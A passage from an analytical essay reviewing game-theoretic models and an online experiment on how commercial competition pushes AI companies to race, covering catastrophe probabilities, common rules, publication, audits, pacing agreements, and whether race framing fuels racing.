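| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Common rule, at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Early arrival matters half as much | 8% | 29.4 months | 49% |
| Early arrival matters twice as much | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
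| Two companies racing | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. The companies still finish after 69 months because by then they have about 2,900 times as much compute as at the start, and growth that large is hard to believe. The version with a 12-month limit is closer to what a government might try.

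The rows that vary how much early arrival matters are directly relevant to the argument about interchangeable products. If similar products make a head start more decisive, the companies race much harder. But Gan argues that a head start may not decide who leads, partly because customers can switch to a later model. Similarity could therefore make the companies race more or less hard.

The share of the extra danger due to the contest depends on the order of the calculation. Removing the contest first lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 12 percent, which is 91 percent of the way to the 6 percent expected under the common rule. If each company first takes full account of the danger it creates for the others, the chance falls from 75 to 33 percent. Removing the contest then lowers it to 6 percent, so the contest accounts for only 39 percent of the gap. The contest and the companies'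 failure to take full account of the danger to others make each other worse, so neither figure alone is the right one.

| Chance of catastrophe at full speed | Contest removed first | Contest removed second | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 91% | 39% | 65% |
| 25% | 69% | 20% | 44% |

Restraint by one company lowers the chance of catastrophe much less than a common rule would. If one of the three companies cuts its research to 0.06 percent, its rivals cut theirs from 50 to 35 percent and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57 percent. That drop is about 27 percent of the reduction a common rule would bring.

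In the model, full publication is as effective as the common rule. If every company published each capability finding immediately, none could get ahead, and research by any company would move all of them closer to the same danger. In practice, companies publish late, keep some work private and cannot keep their findings from foreign rivals. Releasing a finished model's weights, as Moonshot does, is far from full publication.

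The White House Accord leaves the race as it was because its audits do not limit research. The audits could lead companies to do more safety work, but the companies in the model respond by racing faster. If all three put 25 percent of their compute into safety, they raise capability research to 75 percent and leave no compute for customers. The chance of catastrophe falls to 53.6 percent, compared with 4.1 percent for the same safety share under a common rule.

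All these numbers describe an assumed scenario. Gan took the 18 months and the 75 percent from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and assumed many of the other inputs. Gan also imposed the racing speed by adjusting the strength of the contest until 50 percent was each company's best choice. The model therefore shows how strong a commercial contest would have to be if real companies behaved this way, but it cannot show that such a contest makes them hurry.

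If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is below about 12 percent, the other two reasons in the table are enough to push companies past 50 percent, so the contest isn't needed to explain their speed. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5 to 10 percent, though Gan notes that a full-speed takeoff should be more dangerous than the average future.

The model also leaves out revenue during the takeoff period, so a company in the model loses no income when it moves chips from customers to research. This is a serious omission for Anthropic, which owes its suppliers about $70 billion by next September. A company with bills that large might keep more chips for customers, or it might do more research to keep those customers from leaving.

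Gan models customers more carefully in a companion paper, *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), which examines whether extra compute for safety should come from customers or from capability research. The paper covers one regulated company, without rivals who respond. Taking compute from customers does not delay any AI models, and it works best early because safety knowledge gained then protects against all later danger. In the main scenario, a plan that begins with more than a third of compute in safety lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. Customers lose 11.5 percent of the value they would otherwise get from the service during the takeoff period.

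Once capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute, however, it becomes the better place to take compute from, because a small cut causes little delay. Anthropic may be past that point, since almost three quarters of its compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, though Gan notes that this share includes free users and the company's own use of Claude. Which source is better also depends heavily on how much value is placed on serving customers.

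### When rivals can restrain each other

The companies in Gan's model choose a research share and keep it, so none of them can offer to slow down only as long as the others do. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that can make this offer, because they can change speed at any time. Knowledge about safety advances at a constant rate *g*, slower than the firms' top speed. When the more capable of the firms' AI models is ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Each firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at rate *β* with its rival's.

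The result depends on how likely a disaster is per unit of time once the firms are ahead of safety. If that rate is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), racing is stable and firms that start level will not keep pacing. If it is above (1 − *g*)*α*, pacing is stable and constant racing is not. Between these two values, either can last. With *g* = 0.5, *α* = 2 and *β* = 1, the boundaries are 0.5 and 1. At a rate of 0.9, both firms would do better by pacing, but neither can bring that about by slowing down alone.

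These boundaries can also be used to test the argument about interchangeable products. If products become more alike, a firm may gain more from its own progress and lose more from its rival's. Raising both *α* and *β* by 1 leaves the lower boundary at 0.5 and moves the upper one from 1 to 1.5. Pacing remains possible at the same levels of risk, but firms can now also get stuck in a race at risk levels where they would previously have slowed down. If only the harm from a rival's progress grows, the lower boundary falls and pacing becomes possible at lower risk, because firms gain less from advancing together.

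Pacing is harder when firms can hide their models from each other. If a firm works at full speed for six months before its rival notices, while the rival keeps to half speed (*g* = 0.5), the firm gains a lead equal to three months of full-speed work. In the middle range of risk, this cheating can be worthwhile if it goes unnoticed for long enough. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedded evaluators, the first of Amodei's three steps, as a way to detect cheating sooner.

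This is compatible with Armstrong and colleagues' finding in *Racing to the Precipice* that knowing more about rivals is dangerous. In their model, each team learns how strong its rivals are and then makes a single choice, whereas firms here learn what their rivals are doing and can respond. An evaluator who confirms that a rival has slowed down is therefore more useful than a published test score showing that the rival is close behind.

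More openness can still backfire. In Fudenberg and Koh's *Racing to Ruin* (2026), a firm that stops cannot start again, so each would like to see the other stop first. Faster detection means a firm loses less by waiting to confirm that its rival has stopped, which can destroy an agreement to stop immediately. If detection becomes faster still, the agreement can hold again. Both firms race until disaster if each thinks its rival is quite likely to be the kind that never stops.

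### An experiment with a simulated race

The models assume that people calculate their interests correctly. Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, tested how people behave. They recruited 471 people online and analysed 2,888 decisions by the 338 who remained after dropouts and exclusions.

Each participant played a company competing with another participant's company to develop a technology. In every round, each player chose either safe development, which moved them forward one step, or unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps and had a higher immediate payoff. After the first five rounds, each further round had a 20 percent chance of being the last. The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but might then suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which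 the winner had chosen unsafe development, multiplied by a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. For example, with a maximum of 60 percent, a winner who had chosen unsafe development in six of nine rounds faced a 40 percent risk.

The effects the researchers had predicted did not appear. People played unsafely about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, and their general attitude to risk did not predict their choices. The 10 percent group, which the researchers added later, differed from the other two by about a third of a standard deviation, a fairly small effect. The signs of the estimates indicate more unsafe play in that group, as one would expect, although one caption in the paper gives the opposite direction.

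The findings about competition come from analyses that the researchers chose after seeing these results. The clearest finding is that players responded to each other. If a player had just chosen safely, an unsafe choice by the opponent nearly doubled the odds that the player would choose unsafely next, which would raise a 50 percent chance to about 65 percent. The researchers had planned to use a type of regression that allows for lasting differences between pairs. With that type, the odds rose by only about a third, and the result narrowly missed the usual standard of statistical significance (*p* = 0.057).

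The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen safely, each step a player was ahead reduced that player's odds of an unsafe choice by about a quarter in one analysis (*p* = 0.048). When the researchers left out first-round choices, the reduction was about a fifth and could easily have been chance (*p* = 0.113). Among players who had just chosen unsafely while their opponent chose safely, the estimates link a larger lead to higher odds of an unsafe choice.

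Every participant in the experiment also had a rival, so without a comparison group it cannot show that competition made people less careful. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, whereas the models are mainly about disasters that hurt everyone. Online participants playing for small stakes may behave differently from executives with boards, lawyers and years to decide. The experiment does offer some evidence that carelessness spreads from one competitor to another.

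### Whether talk of a race helps to create one

Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh argued in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (2018) that describing AI development as a race is itself risky, because it can make cooperation harder and encourage developers to cut corners.

This could happen in the middle range of risk in Fudenberg and Koh's model, where racing and pacing are both stable, so each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. If executives keep saying that nobody will slow down, they may help make it true. Hostile language could also increase what Armstrong and colleagues call enmity. Where the risk is low enough that only racing is stable, changing the language would not stop the race.

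One reply is that the incentives exist whatever people call them. Fudenberg and Koh quote an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026, when someone asked Hassabis whether he would support a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Amodei agreed that this would be better for the world but said an enforceable agreement was very hard to get. Describing the competition in gentler language would not have produced such an agreement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* also described the pressure to compete, because they wanted help escaping it.

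The objection is more convincing when applied to the claim that the race must be won. People can cite the same pressure as a reason to go faster if they believe rivals will never stop, or as a reason to seek an agreement if they think rivals might. *Against Racing to AGI* argues that cooperation would bring governments most of the benefits they hope to gain by racing, at much less risk.

Every participant in Fernández Domingos and Han's experiment read instructions about a race, so the results cannot show how much that wording affected their choices. A second group with the same payoffs and instructions that don't mention competition would test this directly.
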